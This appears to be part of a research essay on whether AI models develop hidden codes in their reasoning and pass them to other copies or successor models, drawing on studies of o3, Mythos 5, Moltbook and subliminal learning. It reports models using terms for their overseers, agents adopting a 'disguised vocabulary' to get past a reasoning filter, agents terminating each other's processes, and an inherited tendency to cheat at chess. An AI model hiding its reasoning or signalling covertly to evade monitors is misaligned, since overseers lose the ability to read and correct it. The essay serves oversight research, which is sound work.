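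The counts are evidence against o3 hiding its thoughts from people. As 1a3orn points out, a model hiding its thoughts should use more odd words in tests of its behaviour, where a person is more likely to be reading, but o3 used "marinade" slightly more often on science. A model that had learned to disguise all its reasoning would produce the same pattern, though that explanation seems unlikely.

A second copy probably could not understand these words. One critic found that models seemed confused by them when they appeared in a prompt instead of in the model's own reasoning. The critic was not fully convinced by this evidence, and Bronson Schoen, who worked on the scheming study, objected that OpenAI's models keep reasoning and input in separate channels. This is a good objection to using the evidence to explain what the words do inside o3's reasoning, but it matters less for shared codes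 because a message from another copy would normally arrive as input.

### Words that changed their meaning

Some of o3's other words look more like a code. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, examines versions of o3 from different points in its RL training, before any safety training. It tests them in five scenarios, including one that pushes the model to falsify a log. As training went on, the model reasoned more about who or what outside the scenario might be grading or watching it.

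It also used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and increasingly used them to mean the overseer or grading system. In one example, o3 wrote that it wanted "to appear plausible to watchers". Nobody designed this link between word and meaning, and it grew stronger during RL, so it fits the definition of an emergent code better than "marinade" does.

"Watchers" is barely a code, since its ordinary meaning roughly fits. "Aggregator" is harder to guess. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found such terms only after extensive manual review, so an overseer who searched the reasoning for "grader" would have missed them. Once Schoen and Nitishinskaya had found the terms, they could work out the meaning from context.

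A second copy of o3 might well understand "aggregator" in the same kind of scenario. It is less clear that it would read the word the same way in an e-mail about sales figures, where the usual meaning makes sense.

The name of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, is a similar case. METR, which evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, sometimes correctly identified a test as a test but attributed it to the wrong organization, such as Redwood. OpenAI's post suggests that this may not be a simple mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything related to AI safety or evaluation. In the five scenarios, the name appeared more often than "OpenAI". Another company's model could probably infer what "Redwood" meant if its training data included enough text about AI safety.

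### The card-game shorthand of Mythos 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, describes a more extreme case. Anthropic used older Claude models to summarize several hundred thousand transcripts from training. In a few RL environments with very long reasoning, the model began to use invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis. The worst case was a card puzzle, where the reasoning gradually went from readable to incomprehensible in most of the long attempts.

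The published excerpt looks hopeless at first, but much of it can be worked out. The moves fit a version of FreeCell, a form of solitaire in which a player builds columns of descending cards in alternating colours and can park single cards in a few spare cells. One part seems to follow the cells as they fill up:

| Shorthand | Probable meaning |
|---|---|
| {6♠}+2 | The six of spades is in a cell, and two cells are free. |
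| +9♥-(t1-dig):-{6♠ 9♥}+1 | Digging into column 1 sends the nine of hearts to a cell, which leaves one free. |
| +4♣-(t2-dig):-{6♠ 9♥ 4♣}-FULL | Digging into column 2 sends the four of clubs to the last cell. |
| 8♥→CELL-✗-FULL | The eight of hearts now needs a cell, but there is none left. |

The two skull emojis that follow seem to mark a dead end. Other parts of the excerpt also make sense as FreeCell. The nine of hearts goes on the ten of spades and the jack of hearts on the queen of spades, and the rules allow both moves. The text gives "chunk-cap" as 1 when the cells are full, and a FreeCell player with no free cells or empty columns can move only one card at a time.

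So most of this is probably shorthand for a real calculation. A few terms remain obscure, and some of the text is just exclamation, including a long scream and the German word "verdammt" (damn). A person who knows the game can follow much of the text without access to the model's weights.

Another copy could probably read nearly all of it if it had the same puzzle, just as copies of the coin-flip model should understand each other's letters. But a notation for cards and cells is of little use for messages about anything else. Mythos 5 also typically went back to more normal language shortly before it used a tool or replied to a person. Other copies usually see only those tool calls and replies, not the reasoning, so the shorthand would rarely reach them. The main exception is a monitor that reads the chain of thought.

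Anthropic reports that Mythos 5's reasoning was somewhat harder to interpret than that of earlier models, but that the model was generally worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, at concealing its intentions from a monitor that read its reasoning. Anthropic later reported less illegible reasoning in the next version, Mythos 5.1. That version may not be easier to monitor, however, because the UK AI Security Institute has found that recent models are better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to.

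While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5, Anthropic also found one case of deliberate disguise. Anthropic had accidentally started several agents in the same folder to work on maths problems, and they began to shut down each other's processes. Some agents decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary" because they wrongly believed that a filter was searching their reasoning for certain words. This is more worrying than the card notation because nobody had asked them to hide anything. But they were trying to get past the filter, not to communicate with the other copies, which they were treating as rivals.

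### How common unreadable reasoning is

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) compared 14 models. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent answers. The reasoning of Claude models was much easier to read. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to produce less legible reasoning. Harder questions also led to less legible reasoning.

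Jose also cut the reasoning off where it fell below a threshold of legibility and had the models answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%, so the models had been getting something useful from the missing part. This doesn't show that the strange words had a meaning, because cutting the text short also removes any ordinary steps that come later and gives the model less text to reason in.

Jose seems to agree. In a comment on 1a3orn's post shortly before the paper came out, he said he thought the strange words were not really part of the reasoning, and that removing them would make performance worse but "not much worse". A more direct test for a shared code would be to give one copy's illegible passages to a second copy and check whether they help it more than the same words in random order.

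### Why the odd wording appears

Developers often penalize long reasoning because it costs more to run, and this penalty favors compressed text. Mythos 5's card notation looks like such compression. If it is, the symbols have meanings that a second copy could use.

But what looks like shorthand to a person may not be shorter for a model. In one analysis, DeepSeek V3.2 abbreviated "Dog" to "Dg", although it processes "Dog" as one token and "Dg" as two. One passage took 92 tokens in this shorthand and 89 with the words written out. The analyst concluded that the model was imitating people's hurried notes in its training text. Its reasoning also contained a mistake people make when typing Chinese by sound, using one character in place of another that is also pronounced *dào*. This kind of shorthand would be familiar to other developers' models and to people.

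A second explanation is that words in the reasoning may drift from their usual meanings, because training that rewards only the final answer does nothing to preserve them. Schoen considers such drift the most likely way for reasoning to become hard to check without the model intending to deceive. Copies of the model could still share the new meanings.

1a3orn doubts that drift alone explains the new wording. If the wording were no better than English, forcing a model back to English should not reduce its accuracy. DeepSeek found a small drop when it rewarded R1 for sticking to one language. This is fairly weak evidence, because almost any extra training goal might reduce accuracy a little.

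RL can also produce meaningless habits, because it strengthens everything a model wrote in a successful attempt, including a word it repeated by accident. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who keeps wearing the socks from a winning game. Researchers at Meta reported something similar in a coding model they trained. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and faded early in training, but it could increase later if some attempts containing it succeeded. Copies of a model would all share such a habit, but it would not carry any message between them.

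Jose and Schoen both favour a version of this idea in which the odd words help indirectly, perhaps by giving the model extra steps of computation. Nonsense might also help a stuck model change its approach. In one passage, o3 repeated "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" many times, wrote that it was going insane and should step back, and then returned to the task.

Other critics think o3's vocabulary is an accident of one company's flawed training, and that better methods would remove it without making the models less capable. If they are right, the vocabulary would be weak evidence of how other models will develop.

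These explanations may apply to different words. Schoen reports that the long strings of "disclaim" and "illusions" seem to come almost entirely from the safety training that followed RL on ordinary tasks, whereas "watchers" and "scoreboard" had changed meaning before the safety training. That makes it more plausible that the repeated words are useless habits and that the changed meanings come from RL itself.

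### Whether readable reasoning is the default

Schoen argues that the meanings of words drift under RL unless developers prevent it, so readable reasoning is a sign that a developer trained for readability. His main example is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with RL without first giving it readable examples to imitate. Its reasoning was hard to follow, so DeepSeek trained the later R1 on readable text.

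Claude's clear reasoning is weak evidence that models' reasoning stays readable without training to make it so, because Anthropic trained the reasoning of its earlier models directly, and later models learned from that reasoning. Anthropic also accidentally showed some later models' reasoning to the system that graded them.

Critics of Schoen's view think that if a model begins RL with readable reasoning, its reasoning may stay readable without further pressure. 1a3orn adds that RL seems mostly to strengthen patterns a model already has, and that English already offers many shades of meaning, so a model has little reason to build a new system on top of them. The critics also point out that reasoning from most other companies' models is much closer to ordinary English than o3's, even though some of those models are more capable.

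Two results fit poorly with the idea that models' reasoning is readable because of pressure from developers. In Jose's paper, R1-Zero scored 4.59 and R1 scored 4.30 on a scale where higher means less legible, so the readable examples DeepSeek used to train R1 may have made little difference. When OpenAI trained o3's reasoning directly during safety training, the reasoning became more repetitive.

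One critic complains that Schoen's view can explain any result, because if a model's reasoning is readable, the developer must have applied some pressure, and if it is unreadable, that is what RL produces by default. The complaint is fair, but the problem is mainly that developers publish so little about how they train reasoning. Training the same model with the same RL, with and without a reward for readability, could settle much of the question. For now, there is good evidence that meanings can drift during RL, but much weaker evidence that they usually do.

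### Proposals for a private language on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents are supposed to post, opened in January 2026. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents' posts about wanting to talk in private. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* describes one agent complaining that people were taking screenshots, and other agents then proposing an "agent-only language for private communication".

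Much of the agents' talk about private communication was promotion. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, reports that a researcher looked into the three most viral screenshots of such talk. Two were linked to people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* describes an agent that campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents and favoured a messaging app made by its own human user.

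Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how much of the activity came from people. The software behind most of these agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so irregular posting may mean that a person is stepping in. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours scores 1.3. Li classified agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced.

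Li classified 54.8% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as human-influenced and 15.3% as autonomous, with the rest unclear. These shares depend heavily on the method. Five days earlier, using a shorter period and a minimum of three posts, Li had classified 36.8% as human-influenced and 26.5% as autonomous. Li had no posts of known origin to check the results against, so the study relies on a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent's owner had to log it in again. Li says in one place that human-operated agents came back first and in another that the automatic ones did, which weakens this check.

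Talk of secret languages was harder to trace to people than most of the other viral topics. Li could not classify the agent that started it, and its share of posts fell only from 0.75% to 0.48% after the shutdown, while the share of anti-human posts fell by a factor of seven. Li therefore called its origin mixed. The study searched for phrases such as "secret language" and "hidden language", so it measured how often agents talked about a code, not whether they used one. The search would not have matched a post written in ROT13.

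Even the Moltbook agents that nobody prompted to discuss private languages could have picked up the idea from their training data. In 2017, researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained chatbots to bargain over books, hats and balls, without rewarding them for sticking to English. The bots developed a shorthand in which "i i can i i i everything else" meant that the speaker would take three items and leave the rest. Newspapers wrongly reported that Facebook had shut the bots down out of fear. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, told Kahn that the Moltbook agents' talk was "an echo of an echo of an echo", because their training data no doubt included this coverage and a great deal of science fiction.

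Copies of one model may therefore all tend to suggest a secret language, but that tendency does not give them a shared code. Kahn also points out that the agents on Moltbook were no longer in training, so their posts could not change their weights the way RL had changed the Facebook bots' weights. They could still have kept habits from earlier RL or picked up a convention from posts they had just read.

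*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) takes the talk more seriously. It describes an agent that called English wordy, ambiguous and inefficient for machines, and proposed replacing it with a system built on 256 logical symbols. Other agents began what the paper calls a "protocol handshake" rather than dismissing the idea. The paper treats this as an example of "language encryption", in which agents switch to a dialect that people cannot read.

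The example doesn't show that, because agreeing to a proposal is much easier than using the language. "Encryption" is also the wrong word for a system that its inventor explains on a public forum, where an overseer can read the explanation. The claim of efficiency is doubtful too. A choice among 256 symbols can carry 8 bits, but an unusual symbol may take a model several tokens, just as "Dg" takes more tokens than "Dog".

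A lasting private language would also need agents to settle on common usage, and there is little sign that they did. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents on Moltbook changed what they wrote about only modestly over time, did not become more alike when they interacted directly, and did not form lasting shared references. They also rarely held conversations, which gave them few chances to correct each other's misunderstandings. Li found that only about 1% of the links between agents ran in both directions.

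## Evidence on inheritance: whether codes pass to later copies and successor models

The agents on Moltbook could pick up a convention from each other's posts, but a fresh copy that hadn't read those posts couldn't use it. To last, a code has to get into the weights of later models. It might do so by four routes, some of which would transmit a code much better than others.

Copying a model's weights also copies any code they contain, which is the simplest way for a code to be inherited. A developer who builds the next version by training those weights further also passes the code on, unless the extra training happens to erase it.

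Two models may instead share only a base model, the pretrained model from which a developer can build several products. A code that arises during RL on one product is not in the base model, so the other product doesn't inherit it. But both products start with the same associations, so similar training might lead them to similar codes.

A model can also learn from an earlier model's outputs. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an essay from the research organization Forethought, describes how this probably works. A company runs its model on problems with checkable answers, keeps the answers or reasoning from successful attempts, and adds them to the next model's training data. Forethought argues that the old model's habits could pass to the next model this way, even though the text is selected for correctness. It cites experiments in which a student model picked up a teacher's intentions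 even after researchers removed every example in which the teacher acted on them. The case is stronger for codes, because if a code helped the old model get answers right, selecting the right answers would also select the code.

The last route is the web. People publish a lot of text written by models, and some of it ends up in later pretraining data. A code could reach another company's models this way without either company intending it.

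### The argument that a code need arise only once

The 2023 forum argument about chatbots' opening sentences also applies to later models. Suppose a chatbot has learned to put a hint about the answer into its polite opening, and people post its replies online. A later model trained to predict this text word by word may have no good way to guess the answer to a hard question, but it can do better if it notices that "a" in the opening usually comes before the lower of two likely answers. Pretraining will therefore teach it the code, and RL can then strengthen the code without it having to arise by chance again.

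On this view, a code needs to arise only once, in one company's model, to be able to spread to everyone's. It would also be hard to get rid of, because even a model that can solve the problems by itself would predict the old text better if it knew the code. That text includes the old model's mistakes, which only the code helps to predict. The argument's author expected larger models to need less text to learn a code. The author also worried about watermarks, which are hidden patterns that a developer adds to a model's output to identify it later, because any predictable part of a watermark would be a code that people had put on the web themselves.

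The argument's central step is sound, because a model trained to predict text does learn regularities that nobody meant it to learn. But the conclusion holds only if several other assumptions are also true.

For a later model to learn the code from training text, the code has to help predict something else in the same text. A hint about an answer does this because the answer follows it. A signal from an agent to its monitor might not help with prediction unless the published record also includes the monitor's verdict.

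The code also has to improve the later model's predictions enough for the model to learn it. If "a" in the opening settles which of two equally likely answers comes next, knowing the code saves the model one bit each time. If "a" only shifts the odds from 50:50 to 55:45, it saves about 0.007 bits on average. A model might still learn this from a very large amount of text, but such a weak code competes with many other small regularities.

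Separate training runs often produce different codes, and sometimes opposite ones. If half of the chatbots on the web use "a" for the lower answer and half use it for the higher one, the hint is useless to a model that can't tell which chatbot wrote which reply. According to the forum argument, however, replies from one model form a recognizable niche, with their own dates, topics and style. That seems plausible for a popular model but less so for an obscure one.

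The most doubtful assumption is that a model which learns to read a code this way will also write it. The later model can use the "a" to predict the answer, but to predict the "a" it must have computed something about the answer before writing anything. Otherwise the opening is effectively random. Prediction should therefore teach a model to read a code more easily than to write one. RL could then teach it to write the code, since writing it earns reward sooner when the receiver can already read it, but only if something in the new training rewards hiding information.

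### The goblins in OpenAI's models

In the best-documented case of a verbal habit lasting through several models, OpenAI's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. This did not look alarming, but GPT-5.4 then brought a bigger increase, and staff looked for a cause.

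OpenAI traced ChatGPT's goblin mentions to a feature that let users choose its personality. One option, "Nerdy", told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, making mentions about 78 times as common as in other responses. The instructions, which don't mention goblins, explain part of this, and the rest came from training. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher.

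The company applied that reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as mentions of goblins rose during training with the instructions, they also rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions, though from a much lower starting point.

OpenAI describes a loop that could then carry the habit into later training. Reward makes the model write about goblins, some of its outputs go into the data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the fine-tuned model is even more likely to write about them. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples of "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which the company judged to be part of the same habit, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

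The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. For Codex, the company resorted to instructing GPT-5.5 never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (quoted in Willison 2026, a blog about software and language models).

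The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* reports that OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a newly trained base, its first since GPT-4.5. Copied weights and a shared base are therefore unlikely to explain why goblins reappeared in its outputs. Old outputs in the SFT data are the obvious explanation, but the same reward may still have been in use when GPT-5.5's training began and created the habit again. The published account doesn't separate the two explanations. Separating them would take a training run with the reward but without the old outputs, or one with the old outputs but without the reward.

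None of this shows a code passing from one model to another. For "goblin" to carry a message, the model would have to use the word more often when conveying one thing than another, and nothing suggests that it did. At most, a reader could infer from the word which company's model probably wrote the text.

The case does show that an arbitrary preference for certain words can start with a reward on a small part of a model's work, spread to the rest and reappear in a model with a new base. A sender's half of a code is also a preference for certain words, though one that depends on what the sender knows. However, the company noticed the goblins because they kept appearing and were funny, and the comparison that found the reward needed a word to search for. If a code lay in the choice between "however" and "but", staff would have had nothing to complain about and so no word to search for.

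### o3's odd words in GPT-5

o3's strange vocabulary, such as "illusions" and "overshadow", has also appeared in newer OpenAI models. Published excerpts from GPT-5's reasoning include "Now overshadow" and "Ear illusions". METR read 81 reasoning transcripts from two versions of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later model for programming, and found what it called "non-standard language" similar to GPT-5's. In one transcript, the model gave "code illusions" as a reason some solutions in a dataset might be invalid. The sample was small, and METR drew no firm conclusions from it.

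People who follow these models have proposed two main explanations. Either the models share a base model, or OpenAI trained GPT-5 on o3's outputs, including its reasoning. Jerry Tworek of OpenAI said on a podcast that GPT-5 could in some way be considered "o3.1", which fits either explanation. Outsiders have not settled which base models OpenAI used, and they argue largely from prices and release dates.

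A shared base model alone doesn't seem enough to explain why o3 and GPT-5 use the same odd words. The words became common in o3 during RL and safety training, so the base model can't have used them much. For GPT-5 to get them from the base, its own training would have had to make the same words common. That could happen, but when researchers repeatedly trained one small model on coin puzzles, the runs settled on different letters for heads and tails. It is more plausible if OpenAI also reused o3's training tasks and safety training examples, and one commenter thought it mostly had.

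Training on o3's reasoning explains the repetition more directly, but it is unclear why OpenAI wouldn't have filtered out such obvious nonsense. One suggestion is that it tried, but almost every transcript had some odd wording, so no clean set was available. A third possibility is that OpenAI trained o3 and GPT-5 on the outputs of an unreleased model that already wrote this way. Looking for o3's words in GPT-5.5's reasoning would be a good test. GPT-5.5 has a new base, so if the words are there, they probably came through training data or the same rewards.

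The inheritance is also inexact. GPT-5's reasoning sometimes has an apostrophe and a quotation mark in place of a word, which o3's did not. Apollo Research found that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning was in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% of GPT-5's. These foreign words often made sense in place of English ones, so here too an overseer with a translator could read them.

Even if GPT-5 learned o3's words from o3's reasoning, it may not have learned any meaning with them. "Illusions" seems to have been mostly filler in o3, so a successor that copied it would have inherited a verbal habit, not a code. "Redwood" is a better candidate for an inherited code, because GPT-5 used it in much the same way as the o3 training run that OpenAI examined. But the two models could also have each learned that usage from ordinary text about AI safety.

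### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Mentions of goblins are easy to see in training data, but in July 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a preference through data in which nobody can see it. They called this subliminal learning.

In the main experiment, the researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves owls, then ask it to continue lists of numbers. In a typical example from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the list begins 192, 437, 362, 144, 711 and the teacher adds 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. The researchers discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the thousands that remain, without telling it anything about owls. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

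The effect can be very strong, but in one experiment by Feng and colleagues it depended on the fine-tuning method. A student model trained on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time. With a different fine-tuning method on the same lists, it did so 3% of the time.

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed between models with the same base, but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. They also gave a mathematical reason why a shared starting point should help. In a model with just two weights, learning to prefer owls might raise both of the teacher's weights by 1. Each unit of the first weight might add 2 to the model's output on the number task, and each unit of the second might add 1. The teacher's output would then be 3 higher than the student's. Training the student to match the teacher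 changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, so the first weight rises twice as much as the second. Both weights rise, as they did in the teacher, so the student moves some way towards preferring owls although it was trained only on numbers.

In a student with a different starting point, the output might rise by 1 per unit increase in the first weight and fall by 2 per unit increase in the second. To close the same gap, training raises the first weight and lowers the second by twice as much. Overall, this moves the student away from the teacher's change.

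The general version works the same way. Let Δ be the small change that separates the teacher's weights from the shared starting point, and let *J* be the table of how much each output on the unrelated task depends on each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. One small training step moves the student's weights by *η* *J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where *η* is the size of the step. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is

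Δ · (*η* *J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = *η* |*J*Δ|²,

which is a square and so can't be negative. The student never starts by moving away from the teacher, whatever the task, and it moves towards the teacher unless Δ has no effect at all on the outputs. With two different starting points there are two different tables, the result is no longer a square, and the overlap can have either sign.

The proof covers small steps and a student that learns from the teacher's exact outputs. It shows which way the student moves but not how far, so it doesn't establish whether the student will end up naming owls. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, whereas in the main experiment only the teacher's instructions differ. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the case where only the instructions differ. The researchers found that an instruction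 such as "You love cats" acts much like adding one fixed pattern, a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. Fine-tuning on the numbers gives the student a closely aligned pattern. When they removed the pattern from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost nothing passed to the student.

Their account also explains why the effect depends so much on the model. The same pattern makes a model talk about cats and shifts its choice of numbers, but the shift in numbers comes only from how that particular model happens to work. In a test, Blank and colleagues found that OLMo's own patterns made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

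### How well the effect has held up

Other researchers have reproduced subliminal learning but disagree about how robust it is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) take the sceptical position in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on, whose size is called its rank. They found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all of the weights.

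The transfer also depended on the prompt. One student was trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, with an instruction that began "You are ChatGPT". When asked about its favourite animal, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that instruction, 13.0% with no instruction, and 0.9% with the Qwen model's standard instruction. This seriously limits what the result implies about codes, because a sender and a receiver with different jobs will have different prompts.

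Feng and colleagues dispute the first finding. When they chose the best learning rate for each rank, the peak at middle ranks vanished and transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks. More importantly, LoRA was not essential. Anything that stopped the student from fitting its training data too freely strengthened the effect, including a penalty on large changes to the weights, and so did more data, as long as the examples were new. Fine-tuning all of the weights could also pass on the preference, but it took far more lists than the smallest LoRA add-ons did. Large developers have plenty of data, so the effect is harder to dismiss for successor models.

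The claim that teacher and student must share a base has weakened too. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used families of small open models that differ in known ways. Most of the comparisons involved versions of Pythia-160M, a tiny model by current standards. For each pairing, they counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any comparison student trained on neutral numbers did. They then measured how much the counted students' probability of naming the animal had risen.

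| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every comparison student | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| The random weights before pretraining, but not the order of the text | 47% | 6.0 |
| The order of the text, but not the random weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

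The effect therefore doesn't require a shared starting point, but it is much stronger with one. The medians overstate the effect in the weaker pairings because they leave out all the students that didn't stand out. There were exceptions, such as a pairing of Pythia models that shared neither feature but in which the student's probability rose by 61 points.

To test how the numbers carry the preference, Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the lists with one drawn at random to match the teacher's frequencies. The number 654, for example, was still as common as before but was no longer connected to the numbers around it. The Pythia students still showed 40% to 92% of the original effect, and the OLMo students 5% to 36%. Much of the signal in the smaller models therefore came from how often the teacher used each number. An overseer could detect that by counting, but might not learn what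 the counts meant.

Ordinary text may carry preferences between unrelated models more easily than numbers do. In phantom transfer experiments, a teacher model with a preference for something, such as the United Kingdom, answers everyday questions, and a filter removes every answer that mentions the country. Student models from other families trained on the remaining answers still pick up the preference. But Feng and colleagues report that people and language models can often spot traces of the preference in this text, so it probably passes between families partly through ordinary meaning that the filter missed.

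### Why an inherited trait is not a usable code

In these experiments, the student picks up a single fixed trait, a love of owls, through training on thousands of examples that change its weights. It does not identify the examples as a message. To use a code, a teacher would have to be able to send different messages, such as "owl" today and "cat" tomorrow, and the receiver would have to get each one by reading it. A copy that comes across one list of numbers in its work is not trained on that list.

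*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether subliminal learning can pass on a code that the teacher already has. A code is a set of conditional rules, such as "write this word if the test failed" and "if you read this word, assume that the test failed". The researchers trained a teacher on a different conditional rule, which was to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They then had it write 90,000 number lists, which contained no names and no French, and trained a student from the same base model on them. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name from the teacher's training, 20.2% of prompts with other female names, and none with a male name.

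If half of the prompts contain female names and half male, a reader who sees this student answer in French can be certain that the name was female. If it answers in English, the chance of a female name falls only from 50% to 43%. The student therefore inherited a weakened form of one arbitrary rule from data that showed no sign of it. This is the strongest evidence so far that a successor could inherit part of a code without anyone seeing it in the training data.

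This result has two important qualifications. First, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 likeliest next tokens at each point, which contain far more information than the numbers the teacher wrote. Developers do train models this way, but web text and saved answers don't include those probabilities. Second, another version of the experiment used only the written numbers, but it trained the student on 4.5 million lists.

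A large code would also be harder to pass on than a single rule. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues taught a teacher model a made-up function that turned four numbers into four others, which is about as arbitrary as a codebook. When a student learned from the teacher's probabilities on unrelated text, its answers explained 38% of the variation in the function's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a straight-line formula. The answers of a student that learned from the written text alone explained none of the variation, although it did learn to answer with four numbers every time. A successor might likewise produce the right kind of odd wording without having learned what the words stand for.

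Skills and tendencies can transfer more fully. In the same study, a student trained on its teacher's answers to unrelated questions became better at counting letters, with accuracy rising from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another student, trained on number lists from a teacher that cheated at chess, tried to cheat in 58.3% of its games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. A tendency to look for hidden signals, or to send them, might pass to successors more easily than any particular code. Nobody has tested this, and two successors with the tendency would still have to agree on a code.

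### A toy model of a habit over several generations

The goblin case suggests a simple model of when a habit will last, though the model is illustrative and not based on measurements. Suppose that training data from the old model makes up a share *m* of the new model's data, and that the rest doesn't contain the habit. The new model starts with the habit at *m* times its old strength. Reward during RL then multiplies that strength by *r* (unrelated to the *r* in the earlier formula for two-part codes), so the habit changes by a factor of *rm* each generation. It grows if *rm* is more than 1 and fades if *rm* is less than 1.

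With *r* = 5 and *m* = 0.3, the factor is 1.5. A habit that appears in one response in 1,000 reaches about five in 1,000 after four generations. If the developer filters the old model's text so that *m* falls to 0.05, the factor is 0.25, and the habit becomes a quarter as common with each generation. At *m* = 0.2, its frequency stays the same.

Filtering leaves the cause, the reward, in place, though. People write about goblins too, so the rest of the data will contain a few. If that data mentions goblins once in 100,000 responses and reward still multiplies the rate by 5, the habit settles at about six times the natural rate, even with *m* at 0.05. If the developer removes the reward instead and leaves *m* at 0.3, the excess over the natural rate shrinks to 30% of its previous size with each generation and eventually vanishes. OpenAI both filtered the data and removed the reward, which was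 the right choice by this calculation.

A code should be harder to preserve across models than a single habit because it requires two habits, the sender's and the receiver's, and its advantage depends on the product of their strengths. If the new model inherits each habit at 30% of its original strength, the code gives only 9% of its original advantage. The next round of training therefore starts with a much weaker reward for using the code, and the model may learn other ways to improve its score before the code recovers.

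The toy model's weakest assumption is that a new model averages over its training data. A large model can learn different habits for different kinds of text. It might learn an old model's code perfectly from a small share of the data and use it only when imitating that model. The lock-in argument relies on this, and it is roughly how models learned ROT13, which makes up a tiny part of the web. In that case, a low *m* would keep the code out of the new model's ordinary writing without making the model forget it. But if the code was in public text, other companies' models could learn it too, and a developer could use one of them as the monitor.
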